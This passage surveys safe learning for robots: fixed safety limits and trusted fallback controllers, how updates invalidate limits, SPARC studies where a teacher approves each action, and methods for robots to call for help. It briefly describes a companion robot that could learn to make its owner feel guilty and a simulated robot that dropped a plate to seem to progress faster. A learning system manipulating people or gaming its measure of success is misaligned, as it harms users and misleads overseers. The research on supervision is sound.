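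The arm then practised three tasks for 50 episodes each: pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball without sending it out of bounds. On average, it had 73.1 per cent fewer failures that would have needed a person's help than the same learning method without the protection. The task policy changed throughout practice, while the risk model and the recovery policy stayed fixed.

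The learning process therefore could not loosen the limit, but the limit depends on an estimate of risk. The theory behind it assumes that the recovery policy usually chooses a safe action, and the risk model may miss a kind of failure that nobody demonstrated. In simulation, the protected robot still had between about 880 and 3,400 failed episodes per task over a million training steps. That could be acceptable if a failure means fetching a ball, but not if it means injuring someone.

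### A simple trusted controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture combines a capable but untrusted controller, a simple one whose behaviour engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers and install updates safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In the Neural Simplex Architecture (2020), the learned controller also kept training and could regain control.

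Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, applied the idea to a four-legged robot that learned while it walked. The trusted controller has to act before the robot reaches the safety limit, because sensing, computing and moving the legs all take time. If a measurement must stay below c, the learner has control only while the measurement is below ηc, with η less than 1. For example, using assumed numbers, if the body must not tilt more than 20 degrees and η is 0.6, the trusted controller takes over at 12 degrees. It then brings the robot back into the learner's zone and returns control to the learner.

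A policy trained in a simulator did not keep the real robot safe by itself, even though the simulation had varied the delays and friction. With the trusted controller, the robot stayed safe, including when people kicked or pushed it and when a load of about 4 pounds fell on its back. The learner also trained on the trusted controller's rescues. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the robot walked safely in a demonstration with the trusted controller switched off.

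The guarantee holds only if the error in the trusted controller's model of the physics stays within a known limit. Ice or rough ground can push the error past that limit. On simulated terrain with both, the robot fell under one earlier takeover system and collided under another. Mao and colleagues avoided both failures by recalculating the trusted controller from the latest sensor readings, and added a mechanism that estimates the model's error and compensates when it grows too large.

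A trusted controller can bring the robot back to safety only from certain states. If engineers can verify only a small set of these states, the controller has to take over early and often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarged the verified set by switching between several trusted controllers. Their system kept a real mobile robot safe while a policy trained by behaviour cloning steered it along a path.

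### Speech, persuasion, touch and privacy

Physical limits cannot prevent every harm, as the incident in Macau showed. A robot hand can stroke a stranger's cheek gently enough to stay within the energy limit for a face, but the stranger may not want to be touched.

Designers can still set limits on some social behaviour in advance. For example, they can restrict a robot to sentences that people have checked. This rules out sentences that are never acceptable, but the robot can still misuse an acceptable one, such as by congratulating someone at the wrong time. If a language model composes the sentences, people cannot check them all beforehand. A second model can screen them, but its judgements are learned estimates, so it can miss unacceptable sentences.

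A program cannot directly check a rule such as "Do not manipulate people", because the effect of a sentence depends on who hears it. Designers can instead forbid particular acts, such as asking for money or telling a child to keep a secret, and limit how often the robot may repeat a request after a refusal. They should also set fixed limits on what the robot's rewards can depend on, because a companion robot rewarded for time spent with its owner could learn to make the owner feel guilty about leaving.

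A designer can forbid the robot to initiate touch, or require a person's approval before it does. Recognising consent is difficult, so a default of no touch is easier to guarantee than a rule that allows only welcome touch.

Privacy limits have to be in place before learning starts, because deleting a recording does not remove what a policy has already learned from it. Luo and colleagues note that groups of robots can collect experience in homes and workplaces, which makes consent, storage and access part of designing how robots learn. A designer can have the cameras switch off in certain rooms, keep recordings on the robot, and exclude visitors from the training data. These measures control what the robot records and shares, but they do not stop people from feeling watched.

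### How learning can invalidate a limit

An unchanged limit can stop protecting people when something around it changes. Luo and colleagues point out that a guard validated for one controller may not cover the next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing each updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback, because better task performance alone does not show that the combination is safe.

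A change in how the software scales actions is easy to overlook. Many policies put out numbers between roughly −1 and 1, which the software converts into physical movements. With q₁ and q₉₉ as the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data, an output z becomes the movement

q₁ + (z + 1)/2 × (q₉₉ − q₁),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero in the reverse calculation. As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose the training movements ranged from −0.2 to 0.2 m/s and a guard caps the policy's output at 0.5. The robot can then move forwards at no more than 0.1 m/s. If it later learns a faster task and the range becomes −0.8 to 0.8 m/s, the same cap allows 0.4 m/s. Neither the guard nor its number has changed.

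Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, studied such scaling on real arms that learned five tasks in succession. The average final score was 95.3 out of 100 when they set the scale once beforehand, from eight teleoperated recordings that covered the expected movements, and 59.0 when they recalculated it for each new task. They measured task performance rather than safety, but a constant scale also preserves the meaning of a bound. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) treats a policy with a new scale as a different policy, even if its learned parameters are identical. Stating a cap in physical units and applying it after the conversion is safer still, because a new scale cannot affect the cap.

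Changes to the robot or its surroundings can also invalidate a limit. In the stopping example, if worn brakes or a heavier load reduced the deceleration from 2 to 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1.23 m/s would need 0.88 metres to stop instead of half a metre. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) found that an outdated shield allowed collisions, mainly when braking was weak and the mass was high. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

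A shield may not detect that its model has become wrong. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes making the filter more cautious when the policy is unsure. This assumes that the policy's confidence drops in the same places where the filter's model fails. The filter would not become more cautious if the policy were confidently wrong, as with the cup-placing robot that followed the towel.

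People need to revise fixed limits from time to time without letting the learning process change them. Luo and colleagues describe ENPIRE, a system in which AI agents rewrite a robot's training software. The agents can use the safety and reset services, which come from an earlier stage that people guide, but cannot modify them. Luo and colleagues also recommend recording which version of each component a safety check covered, so that changing any component marks the check as out of date. Whoever approves an update can then see which checks to repeat.

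## Starting with a person who approves each action

Fixed limits can stop a robot tutor from telling a child to keep a secret, but they cannot ensure that it congratulates her at a good moment. While the robot is still learning, a person can judge whether the moment is right for each action. SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), the method behind the adult's tablet in Plymouth, lets the robot learn from these judgements. Its designers hoped that the person would have less to do as the robot's proposals improved, until the robot could act without approval.

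### The procedure

SPARC starts with a robot that has no policy. The teacher operates it, choosing each action while she watches the person it is interacting with. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz set-up, because that person usually does not know that someone is controlling the robot. The software stores each choice with the situation in which she made it, and soon begins to propose actions based on these examples. The teacher can confirm a proposal, refuse it or choose something else. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the proposed action after a short delay.

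*Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) compares this to predictive text on a phone, which suggests words but leaves the choice to the user and adapts to the user's choices. The robot can learn from an error without making it, because the teacher can reject a bad proposal before the robot acts on it. The proposals also show the teacher what the robot has learned so far. If engineers collected her demonstrations and trained the robot afterwards, she would find this out only once it was acting by itself.

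The 2017 version keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and the robot repeats four steps:

1. It selects the action with the highest value and looks at the object or place involved, so that the teacher can see what it is about to do.
2. It waits two seconds.
3. If the teacher chooses another action in that time, the robot carries out her choice, which earns a reward r of 0.5. Otherwise it carries out its own proposal, which earns 0.25.
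4. It updates the value of the action it carried out:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a)].

Here α sets how far one lesson moves the value, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and max Q(s, ·) is the highest value of any action in the same situation. Standard Q-learning uses the highest value in the next situation instead, so that a later success also raises the value of the steps that led to it. The researchers left this out so that the robot would learn only from its teacher.

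The teacher never has to give a reward, because the software infers it from what she does. When she overrules a proposed action, that action keeps its old value, so the robot stops proposing it only once her preferred action has a higher value.

### When silence counts as approval

The software gives the same reward every time a teacher lets a proposal pass. She may approve of the proposal, but she may also be watching the child instead of the screen, have run out of time, or think the proposal is poor but harmless.

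Senft and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher allows a bad action because she is inattentive or slow, the robot becomes more likely to propose it again, and she has to correct it later. Some mistakes also combine into loops, in which the robot moves left, then right, then left again until she breaks the cycle.

The update rule shows how much extra work this makes. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and all values start at zero. If the teacher misses the same bad proposal three times, its value reaches about 0.074. Her first correction raises the right action only to 0.057, so the robot repeats the bad proposal and she has to correct it a second time. After ten misses, she needs four corrections. A correction counts for twice as much as silence, which helps to offset an occasional lapse but not a habit of looking away. Such habits are likely when the work is dull or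 the supervisor is remote.

The teacher's silence here both lets the action happen and teaches the robot that the action was right, but designers can separate these effects. In *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot*, by Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), the robot carried out proposals that its teacher left unanswered but scored them 0, compared with 1 for a proposal he confirmed and −1 for one he refused. An unnoticed mistake could still affect the person in front of the robot, but it no longer counted as a good example.

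### Forty teachers in a simulated kitchen

The 2017 study compared SPARC with teaching by reward. It used a copy of the simulated kitchen in which Thomaz and colleagues had asked people to teach a robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put a bowl on the table, add two ingredients, mix them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. It could face more than 10,000 different situations, and many actions, such as putting the spoon in the oven, sent it back to the start.

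In the reward method, people praised or criticised each action after it happened. They could also click on an object to hint that the robot should use it, but they could not choose every action or stop a bad one.

Forty people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, taught the robot in three sessions with each method. Half began with SPARC. After each session the robot made one attempt without help.

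| | SPARC | Rewards and hints |
|---|---|---|
| Median teaching time, first session with first method | 9.0 min | 16.3 min |
| Average workload, first method tried | 8.95 | 12.9 |
| Average workload, second method tried | 7.44 | 13.9 |
| Expert's average teaching time | 0.6 min | 4.5 min |
| Expert's average failures while teaching | 0 | 3.2 |

(The workload score averages people's ratings of things like mental demand, effort and frustration, and a higher score means more work.)

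The robot learned to bake the cake in 79 of the 120 SPARC sessions. Only five of the 40 participants ever taught it to do so with rewards and hints. By their last SPARC session, more than half of the participants taught the whole task without any failures.

The expert was one of the researchers, who taught the robot five times with each method and followed the best possible strategy. The robot eventually learned with both methods, but it failed 3.2 times on average before learning with rewards and never failed with SPARC. This follows almost directly from the design, because a teacher who knows the right action and can always impose it in time never has to let a failure happen. The experiment confirms that two seconds were enough for an expert in this kitchen.

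The gap in success rates is less certain. Nearly everyone in the original study succeeded with rewards. The researchers suggest that their own participants did worse because they knew less about machine learning and did not reward correct actions consistently. The researchers also rebuilt the kitchen without the original code, and some details of the learning method differed.

Thirty-eight of the 40 participants preferred SPARC, and half of all participants gave control as the reason for their preference. Ten thought rewards were the more natural way to teach, some because the robot seemed to think for itself or learn from its mistakes, but most of these ten still preferred to be in charge.

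Fifteen participants were also willing to let the robot bake an entire cake without a single command before they declared it ready. This carried little risk, since a complete run took little time and mistakes did no harm.

For the same reason, the kitchen tests also can't show how SPARC would work with real people. The kitchen doesn't change while the teacher thinks, each action always has the same result, and the right recipe is known in advance. The researchers acknowledge that a robot could have succeeded by replaying its teacher's clicks, although what it learned also let it skip detours and continue from wherever it was. A child keeps playing while the teacher decides, may react differently to the same words the next day, and can't be returned to an earlier state after a hurtful remark.

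The same group had reported in 2015 that a teacher's workload fell over time in an experiment where a second robot stood in for the person. That experiment did not show whether the same would happen with children.

### The school study

Senft and colleagues tested SPARC in 2019 with 75 children, whose average age was 9.4, in three groups of 25. In the first group, a passive robot gave the instructions and then offered no help. In the second, a teacher supervised the robot using SPARC. In the third, the robot used the policy from the supervised sessions and acted without needing approval. Each child played four rounds of the food-web game and took a knowledge test before, halfway through and after.

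One person, a doctoral student in psychology, taught the robot throughout. She knew little about machine learning and did not know what the researchers expected to find, although she later became a co-author of the paper. She practised with two children, and then the researchers erased what the robot had learned and began the study.

With 210 inputs, 655 possible actions and only 25 sessions, the robot could not hope to see every combination. The teacher therefore marked on her tablet what had mattered to each choice, such as a particular animal, and the software stored the action with only the relevant inputs. Twice a second it compared the current situation with its stored examples. Winkle and colleagues, who adapted the method, give the comparison as

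similarity = 1 − (sum of squared differences)/n,

expected reward = similarity × stored reward,

where n is the number of inputs compared and each input lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the teacher once congratulated a child when two relevant inputs were 0.2 and 0.9, and they are now 0.3 and 0.7. The similarity is 1 − (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.975. If she confirmed that congratulation, with a stored reward of 1, its expected reward is also 0.975. If she refused it, the figure is −0.975. For each action the software uses the most similar example, and it proposes the action with the highest expected reward if that exceeds a threshold.

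After just over three hours of interaction with children, the robot had learned a recognisable version of the teacher's behaviour. It used and avoided the same kinds of help as she had. For example, like her, it moved animals close to their food as a hint but never all the way. Its timing for each kind of action, measured from the last time an animal ate, matched hers, but it used most kinds of action at different rates than she did.

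The children's play also improved. They discovered more correct links between animals and food with either active robot than with the passive one, and the researchers found no difference between the supervised and autonomous robots. Children with the supervised robot kept their animals alive longer than children with the passive one did. The autonomous robot seemed to have a similar effect, but the evidence fell just short of the researchers' threshold.

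The knowledge tests are harder to interpret. The researchers calculated how much of the knowledge a child lacked at the start she had gained by the end:

gain = (final score − initial score)/(maximum score − initial score).

The averages were 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one, and the analysis favoured no real difference between them. This does not establish that the autonomous robot taught as well as one under a teacher's control. Children learned just as much from a robot that gave them no help, so the tests could not have distinguished a good tutor from a mediocre one. Senft and colleagues showed that the learned policy was better than doing nothing, but only in the game, and they note that they did not compare it with random behaviour or hand-written rules.

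In the autonomous condition, the software accepted each of the robot's proposed actions after the usual delay. *LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021) reports that the researchers had also switched learning off. For ethical reasons, the teacher and another experimenter stayed in the room with every child in all three groups, out of the child's view. The study therefore tested removing a person's approval only when the robot had stopped learning and two adults were in the room.

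### Why the teacher kept intervening

Senft and colleagues expected that, as the robot improved, the teacher would accept more of its proposals, refuse fewer and choose fewer actions herself. But all three numbers stayed roughly constant from the first child to the twenty-fifth.

Yet the teacher said her work became easier. Later in the study, she sometimes typed notes on a laptop at the start of a session while glancing at the tablet. Her diary helps explain this.

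In the first three sessions, she concentrated on making the robot behave well and paid little attention to its proposals. By the third she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions", and knew she was refusing more than she wanted to. From about the fourth session she looked at the proposals but gave them little credit, and found the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about the twelfth she began to trust it, though never completely. In session 13 she noticed that it often suggested good things and that she skipped them automatically. After many sessions, she wrote that she still tended not to let it carry out its proposals "even when they are valid".

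The researchers mainly blame the pace of the robot's proposals, which sometimes left her no time to judge them, so cancelling was the safe response. This would explain the early sessions better than the later ones, when she found the controls easy and recognised that many proposals were good. Habit probably played a part, and so did her view of her job. Winkle and colleagues reported in 2021 that towards the end she deliberately used some actions more often, because the robot rarely started them and she wanted it to learn them. Some of her late inputs were therefore extra lessons rather than signs that the robot needed help.

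A hurried teacher who cancels out of habit can also slow the robot's learning. Each time the teacher refused a good proposal, the software stored it as an example of what not to do. A teacher who is too relaxed causes the opposite problem, reinforcing bad actions by staying silent.

A teacher may also refuse the right action because the robot proposed it too early. In the log of one child's first minute, the robot proposed congratulations at 6.6 seconds and the teacher answered "wait", then chose congratulations herself at 9.1 seconds.

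The number of refusals is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot is ready. The teacher was still refusing many proposals at the end, but the policy then did reasonably well without her. Someone who waited for the refusals to stop might have supervised that robot indefinitely. Someone could also stop supervising too early, because a bored teacher can accept more proposals while the robot learns nothing.

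The researchers' plan ended the teacher's supervision after 25 children, so the study cannot show when she would have chosen to stop. Another teacher might have taken more or less time to trust the robot.

### A robot coach in a gym

Winkle and colleagues reused SPARC in 2020 for a longer task. A humanoid robot, Pepper, stood beside a treadmill and coached people through Couch to 5km, a British health service programme that takes beginners from short runs to half an hour of continuous running in 27 sessions. Ten people started, and nine completed the study. A professional fitness instructor helped design the robot's actions and then taught it over 151 sessions. One author had also worked on the school study, so this was not an independent replication.

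One part of the coach's software learned to choose the type of action, such as praise or a time check, while another learned to choose the style, such as challenging or sympathetic. The software's inputs included the runner's speed, heart rate and personality. The robot then led 28 sessions without the instructor's input according to the 2020 count, or 32 according to the count published in 2021. The runners did not know about this change.

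The trained robot's mix of actions resembled the instructor's. The instructor had identified two runners as needing different kinds of support, and the trained robot treated them differently, while a robot following hand-written rules treated them almost identically. But the rule-based robot had fewer ways to adapt, because the instructor had left jokes and requests to speed up out of its rules. He could not specify when they would be safe.

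The coach did not learn when to stay quiet. It proposed an action every time it received new information, which was twice a second. The researchers had limited it to one proposal every ten seconds to avoid flooding the instructor's tablet. For the autonomous sessions, they lengthened the interval to 30 seconds, which matched the rule-based robot. In effect, the programmers decided how often the robot carried out the actions it chose.

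Winkle and colleagues suspect that the causes are the learning method and the lack of any way to teach "do nothing". The similarity formula supports this suspicion. Even if every input differs by 0.3 from a stored example, the similarity is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Almost any situation therefore looks like a good time for something the teacher once approved, and a threshold has little room to distinguish between situations. The system also does not record the teacher's silences, which might be the best examples of when to do nothing.

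As in Plymouth, the instructor was still refusing many of the robot's proposals when training ended, and the switch to autonomous sessions followed the study's schedule. He stayed in the gym during those sessions, as he and the researchers had always intended. One runner said his presence let her follow the robot knowing she had support if anything went wrong. In both studies, the robot learned enough to act without approval, but its teacher's behaviour gave little sign that it had.

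Keeping the teacher available had another advantage. When the running became harder, the instructor asked for a cool-down at the end of each session. The robot had no examples of a cool-down, so if it had already been working alone, its actions would have been guesses. Because the instructor was still approving its actions, he could teach it the cool-down first.

Other researchers have avoided continuous approval. In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) objected that SPARC needs an expert throughout the teaching and had not been shown to reduce the expert's work. They asked a therapist to help older adults with mild dementia or cognitive impairment through a set of exercises, and recorded how much assistance the patients received. They combined these records with the therapist's knowledge of each patient in a simulator, which produced a starting policy for the robot.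 The robot then worked with the patients by itself and continued to adapt. Across 22 patients, its assistance eventually matched what the therapist preferred.

This moves the therapist's work to the beginning, which is attractive where therapists are scarce. But the robot's help matched the therapist's preferences only eventually. Until then, nobody was approving it, and the safety of those sessions depended on the quality of the starting policy. Choosing how much help to give in a fixed exercise is also a narrower task than deciding what to say to a child.

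### Therapy for autistic children

Therapy for autistic children is intensive and usually one-to-one, so therapists have a strong reason to want help from robots, but they also have a strong reason to supervise them. *Robot-Enhanced Therapy* (Cao, Esteban and colleagues, 2019) describes the system built by DREAM, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2019 and also funded the work on SPARC.

The DREAM robot practised imitation, taking turns and joint attention with children. Joint attention means looking at the same thing as someone else. The robot followed scripts that therapists had written. Cameras tracked the child's gaze, movements and expression, and software estimated how well the child was doing. If the child lost interest, the robot paused the script and tried to win back their attention. A therapist watched on a screen and could replace any action before the robot carried it out.

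The project's researchers considered full autonomy unworkable at the time, because the robot's choices could never be perfect and had to suit each child's condition. In real sessions, the project's software recognised facial expressions correctly only 63.71 per cent of the time, so a robot that relied on these readings alone would often misjudge a child's mood.

DREAM included SPARC so that the robot could learn from the therapist's corrections. The planned behaviour still came from scripts, though, so good clinical results would support using a supervised robot with well-written scripts much more than using a policy learned from scratch, as in Plymouth.

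In the first phase, eleven children worked with a teleoperated robot, with mixed results across the three skills. In the next, 27 children took part in a randomised comparison of the supervised autonomous robot with ordinary therapy. Both groups improved, and the difference between them was not significant, but with so few children a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Four therapists who had used the system for about six months liked it and said it reduced their burden. They also wanted more accurate recognition and a simpler screen.

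David, Baxter and colleagues (2025) reported two later, larger randomised trials from the same project in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 sessions in a clinic. Those who worked with a robot did as well as those in conventional therapy and were more engaged. The researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact, according to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026). In the second trial, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions with a simpler set-up meant for schools and homes, and outcomes were again equivalent to those of standard treatment.

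Whether these trials support reducing supervision depends partly on how much the robots decided for themselves. In the first trial, a human mediator worked alongside the robot, and DREAM's clinical system was the one a therapist could overrule. The project also developed a simpler tablet version for use outside the clinic, in which a caregiver monitored the robot and had a control panel. The available evidence therefore suggests that the robots had limited autonomy and an adult close by.

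Both trials compared robot-assisted therapy with ordinary therapy, not a supervised robot with an unsupervised one, so they cannot show what the supervisor contributed. The Star notes that neither trial included a group of children who received no therapy, so equal outcomes do not by themselves prove that either treatment caused the improvement. The trials do show that a supervised robot can take part in therapy without making the results worse, which is useful to a clinic that plans to keep the therapist.

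Zhaisanbek, Karibzhanova and colleagues (2025), in *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*, reviewed 20 studies and found that robots were also effective as an addition to therapy for these children, though few of the studies had looked at long-term effects. Meanwhile, researchers have been giving therapy robots more autonomy. A 2016 review of robots for autistic children, *Mapping Robots to Therapy and Educational Objectives for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, found that people teleoperated the robot in 19 studies, shared control with it in three and left it to run by itself in ten. Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, observe a move from Wizard of Oz control towards more autonomy. Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, in *Robots for Autism Therapy*, which covers 304 studies up to 2024, see the same trend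 in longer trials outside the laboratory.

These counts need careful interpretation because a robot can run by itself without having learned anything. A robot that follows a fixed script needs no operator and is easy to check in advance. More autonomy across the field therefore does not show that teachers have successfully handed control to robots they taught.

### How often the robot should propose

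A robot that proposes actions too often tires its teacher and worsens the teaching it receives. A designer should start with a low limit on how often the robot proposes and let the teacher change it, as Senft and colleagues recommended after reading the diary. The gym's ten seconds is a reasonable figure to try first for a similar task. In the minute that the Plymouth log covers, a proposal was awaiting an answer for about 17 seconds. During that time the teacher also had to watch the child and think about what she would do next.

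A limit has a cost, since it can hold back a good proposal as easily as a bad one. Winkle and colleagues reduced this cost by ranking the waiting actions, so that some kinds went first. It is better still to teach the robot when to do nothing. The software could store moments when the teacher was attentive and chose not to act, and count "do nothing" as an action she can confirm. (A robot could also ask only when it is unsure, but then its own estimate of doubt decides what the teacher sees.)

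### How long the window should last

The window has to be long enough for the teacher to replace an action, which is the slowest response she may need to make. In the Plymouth log, she answered "wait" within 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, but her two replacements took 2.8 and 6.1 seconds. With the kitchen's two-second window, the robot would have carried out both proposals she wanted to replace, unless the deadline had made her faster. The log covers only one minute with one teacher, so a designer should measure response times for the actual task and look at the slowest ones rather than the average.

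A longer window delays every action the teacher doesn't answer. In Plymouth, the natural time to congratulate the child was about two seconds after an animal ate, so a robot that waited six seconds would have praised her after she had moved on. The interface eases this conflict with a confirm button, which starts a good action at once, and a "wait" button, which the teacher can press quickly to get time to choose a replacement.

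The robot can also treat silence differently depending on the action. A time check does little harm, so the robot can carry it out if nobody answers before the window closes. Running faster could injure someone, so the robot should cancel that request if nobody answers. The instructor's list of actions too risky for hand-written rules is a good starting point for deciding which actions need explicit approval.

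Whatever the window, the software should record confirmed, unanswered and refused proposals separately, and distinguish "not now" from "wrong". Otherwise the records won't show whether a teacher was satisfied or distracted, and a good action proposed at the wrong moment will look like a bad action.

### Who should teach

The teacher should know the task and the people involved. In the gym, the instructor learned that one runner always started too fast and that another needed more of a challenge, and the robot's behaviour came to reflect this knowledge, which no engineer could have written down beforehand. The teacher does not need to understand the algorithm, but does need practice with the controls. Kitchen participants who began with SPARC took a median of 9.0 minutes to teach the robot in their first session and 2.5 minutes in their third. The Plymouth teacher still felt she was struggling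 in her third session, after two practice sessions. It would be sensible to discard lessons from this early period, or at least give them less weight.

A robot with one teacher also learns that person's style. In the kitchen's 79 successful SPARC sessions, people used 47 different ways to bake the same cake. Such differences are harmless in baking, but a school may not want its robot to learn one person's idea of when a child deserves praise. A second teacher could reveal these personal habits, though the two may contradict each other. The school and gym studies each relied on one teacher, so they cannot show how the software would handle conflicting instructions.

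The teacher also should not be the only person who decides when approval can end. She knows the robot's behaviour better than anyone, but the Plymouth teacher kept refusing proposals that she considered valid, and a more trusting teacher might have stopped checking them. As a further check, the robot can make proposals without carrying them out, and someone who did not teach it can judge them afterwards without a time limit.

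## Letting the robot decide when to call for help

A teacher who approves each action has to watch constantly, even when most of the robot's proposals are good. Designers can instead let the robot work by itself and call someone when it needs help. Nobody is then watching for problems that the robot's software fails to detect, so safety depends heavily on what triggers a call.

### Who notices the problem

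A person who decides when to step in, as in HG-DAgger, can use everything they see and know. They can notice that a glass is cracked or that a child is about to cry, even if the robot can't detect either. But they have to watch constantly, and distracted or trusting supervisors step in late. Software can check the robot continuously, many times a second, but only for the signs its designers chose.

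One sign that a robot should call for help is novelty, meaning how much the current situation differs from those in its training. Designers often measure novelty by training several copies of a policy on different samples of the same demonstrations and comparing the actions they propose. The copies tend to agree where they had plenty of examples and disagree where they had few. Another sign is risk, an estimate of how likely the task is to fail from the current state.

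Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined these signs. Their robot measures novelty by the variance of the actions its copies propose. It also learns Q(s, a), the discounted probability that it will complete the task if it takes action a in situation s, and calculates

risk = 1 − Q(s, a).

The robot calls for help if either its novelty score or its risk score exceeds its threshold. It needs both because novelty alone would miss some dangerous moments in familiar situations. For example, a robot that feeds someone brings a utensil close to their mouth at every meal, where a small error matters. The risk estimate is unreliable in situations unlike those it was trained on. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions nearly match theirs and the risk has fallen well below the level that triggers a call. The gap between these two risk levels stops control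 from switching back and forth.

The user sets a budget for calls, such as 1 per cent of time steps, and the software calculates thresholds so that 1 per cent of the situations the robot has already visited would exceed them. This makes the workload easier to plan, but the budget reflects how much help people are willing to give, which may be less than the robot needs.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. After training, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a person had decided when to step in. Without either the novelty score or the risk score, it succeeded in 49. When it could call for help, it completed all 20 attempts. The method also needed more teaching because people kept control for longer, averaging 43.6 actions per successful training episode instead of 20.3.

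A threshold for requesting help that suits a beginner may not suit the robot later. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show this in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* with a simulated car that asked for help when its uncertainty about what to do passed a fixed threshold. It did not ask when the car in front suddenly turned, although the human expert thought it needed help. Once proficient, it asked for help on a curve it could handle.

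AIM learns from a person who watches the robot and steps in. It learns a score that is low for the person's actions and high for robot actions that differ from them by more than a set amount. As the robot's actions become more like the person's, it asks for help less often. In simulated driving and grid puzzles, AIM improved on ThriftyDAgger by 40 per cent in takeover cost and learning efficiency. But it treats a different action as a sign of trouble, and Hoque and colleagues had already objected that such differences may be harmless when a gripper is moving through empty space and serious when it is grasping something.

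### Asking when the task stops progressing

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, monitor the task instead of the policy. A separate pretrained model looks at the camera images and the written instruction and estimates the robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then calculates the rank correlation ρ between progress and time. This is +1 if progress rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and near 0 if there is no trend. The robot calls for help in either of two cases:

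- Progress is dropping: ρ is below −0.9 over the last 75 estimates, and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest point in that period.
- Progress has stalled: ρ is below 0 over the last 225 estimates.

For example, the first rule detects a dropped block, and the second detects an arm that keeps missing its grasp. The first rule also requires a minimum decline, because the correlation ignores size and a tiny but steady decline would otherwise trigger a call.

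After the robot calls for help, the person completes the attempt, and the policy trains on what they did. The progress model and the thresholds stay the same as the policy learns. This is useful because a trigger based on the policy's own uncertainty may need recalibration after every update.

The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm against ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger. Diff-DAgger calls for help when the policy's measured uncertainty about its proposed action is high. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded without help, before training and after two rounds of corrections.

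| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35 | 45 | 50 | 30 |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so a difference of five percentage points is a single attempt. Reward-DAgger had a clearer advantage in the timing of its calls for help. It rarely interrupted attempts that were going well, while the two older methods often did.

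However, the robot calls for help only after something has visibly gone wrong, and it can stall for several seconds before calling. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the method's use where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. The method could also miss harm that looks like progress, as when the simulated robot learned to drop a plate onto its target, which got the plate there faster.

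### FIPER, step by step

FIPER tries to give a warning before the task fails. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, designed it to learn only from successful runs, because staging failures can damage the robot and nobody can stage every kind. It works as follows:

1. It scores how unfamiliar the scene is. Two small neural networks receive the policy's internal summary of what the robot observes. One has random settings that never change, and the researchers train the other to reproduce its output on successful runs. The second network learns to do this only for familiar scenes, so a large gap between the two outputs indicates an unfamiliar one.
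2. It scores how uncertain the policy is about what to do. The policy generates a batch of possible action sequences for the same scene, and FIPER measures how scattered they are.
3. It adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so that one odd moment does not cause an alarm.
4. It raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

The second step uses entropy, because variance would confuse having two good options with having no idea. With p(i) as the share of sampled actions that fall in range i, entropy is

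H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i).

If half of the samples steer the arm to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the variance is large, but the entropy is only 1 bit because the policy has two clear plans. If the samples were spread evenly over eight ranges, the entropy would be 3 bits.

FIPER requires both signs because either one alone is often harmless. A policy may work well in an unfamiliar scene, and it may be briefly uncertain during a successful run because the people who taught it did the task in different ways.

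Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, with 50 successful runs each for training and calibration, and two real ones, with ten each. The real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair into position. To cause failures, the researchers changed things like the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. They also compared three kinds of threshold and tried an alarm that needed only one of the two signs. These are the averages over the five tasks:

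| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Set separately for each moment | 91% | 65% |
| Both signs | Band around the average run | 72% | 84% |
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 87% |
| Either sign | Set separately for each moment | 100% | 5% |
| Either sign | Band around the average run | 98% | 18% |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 43% |

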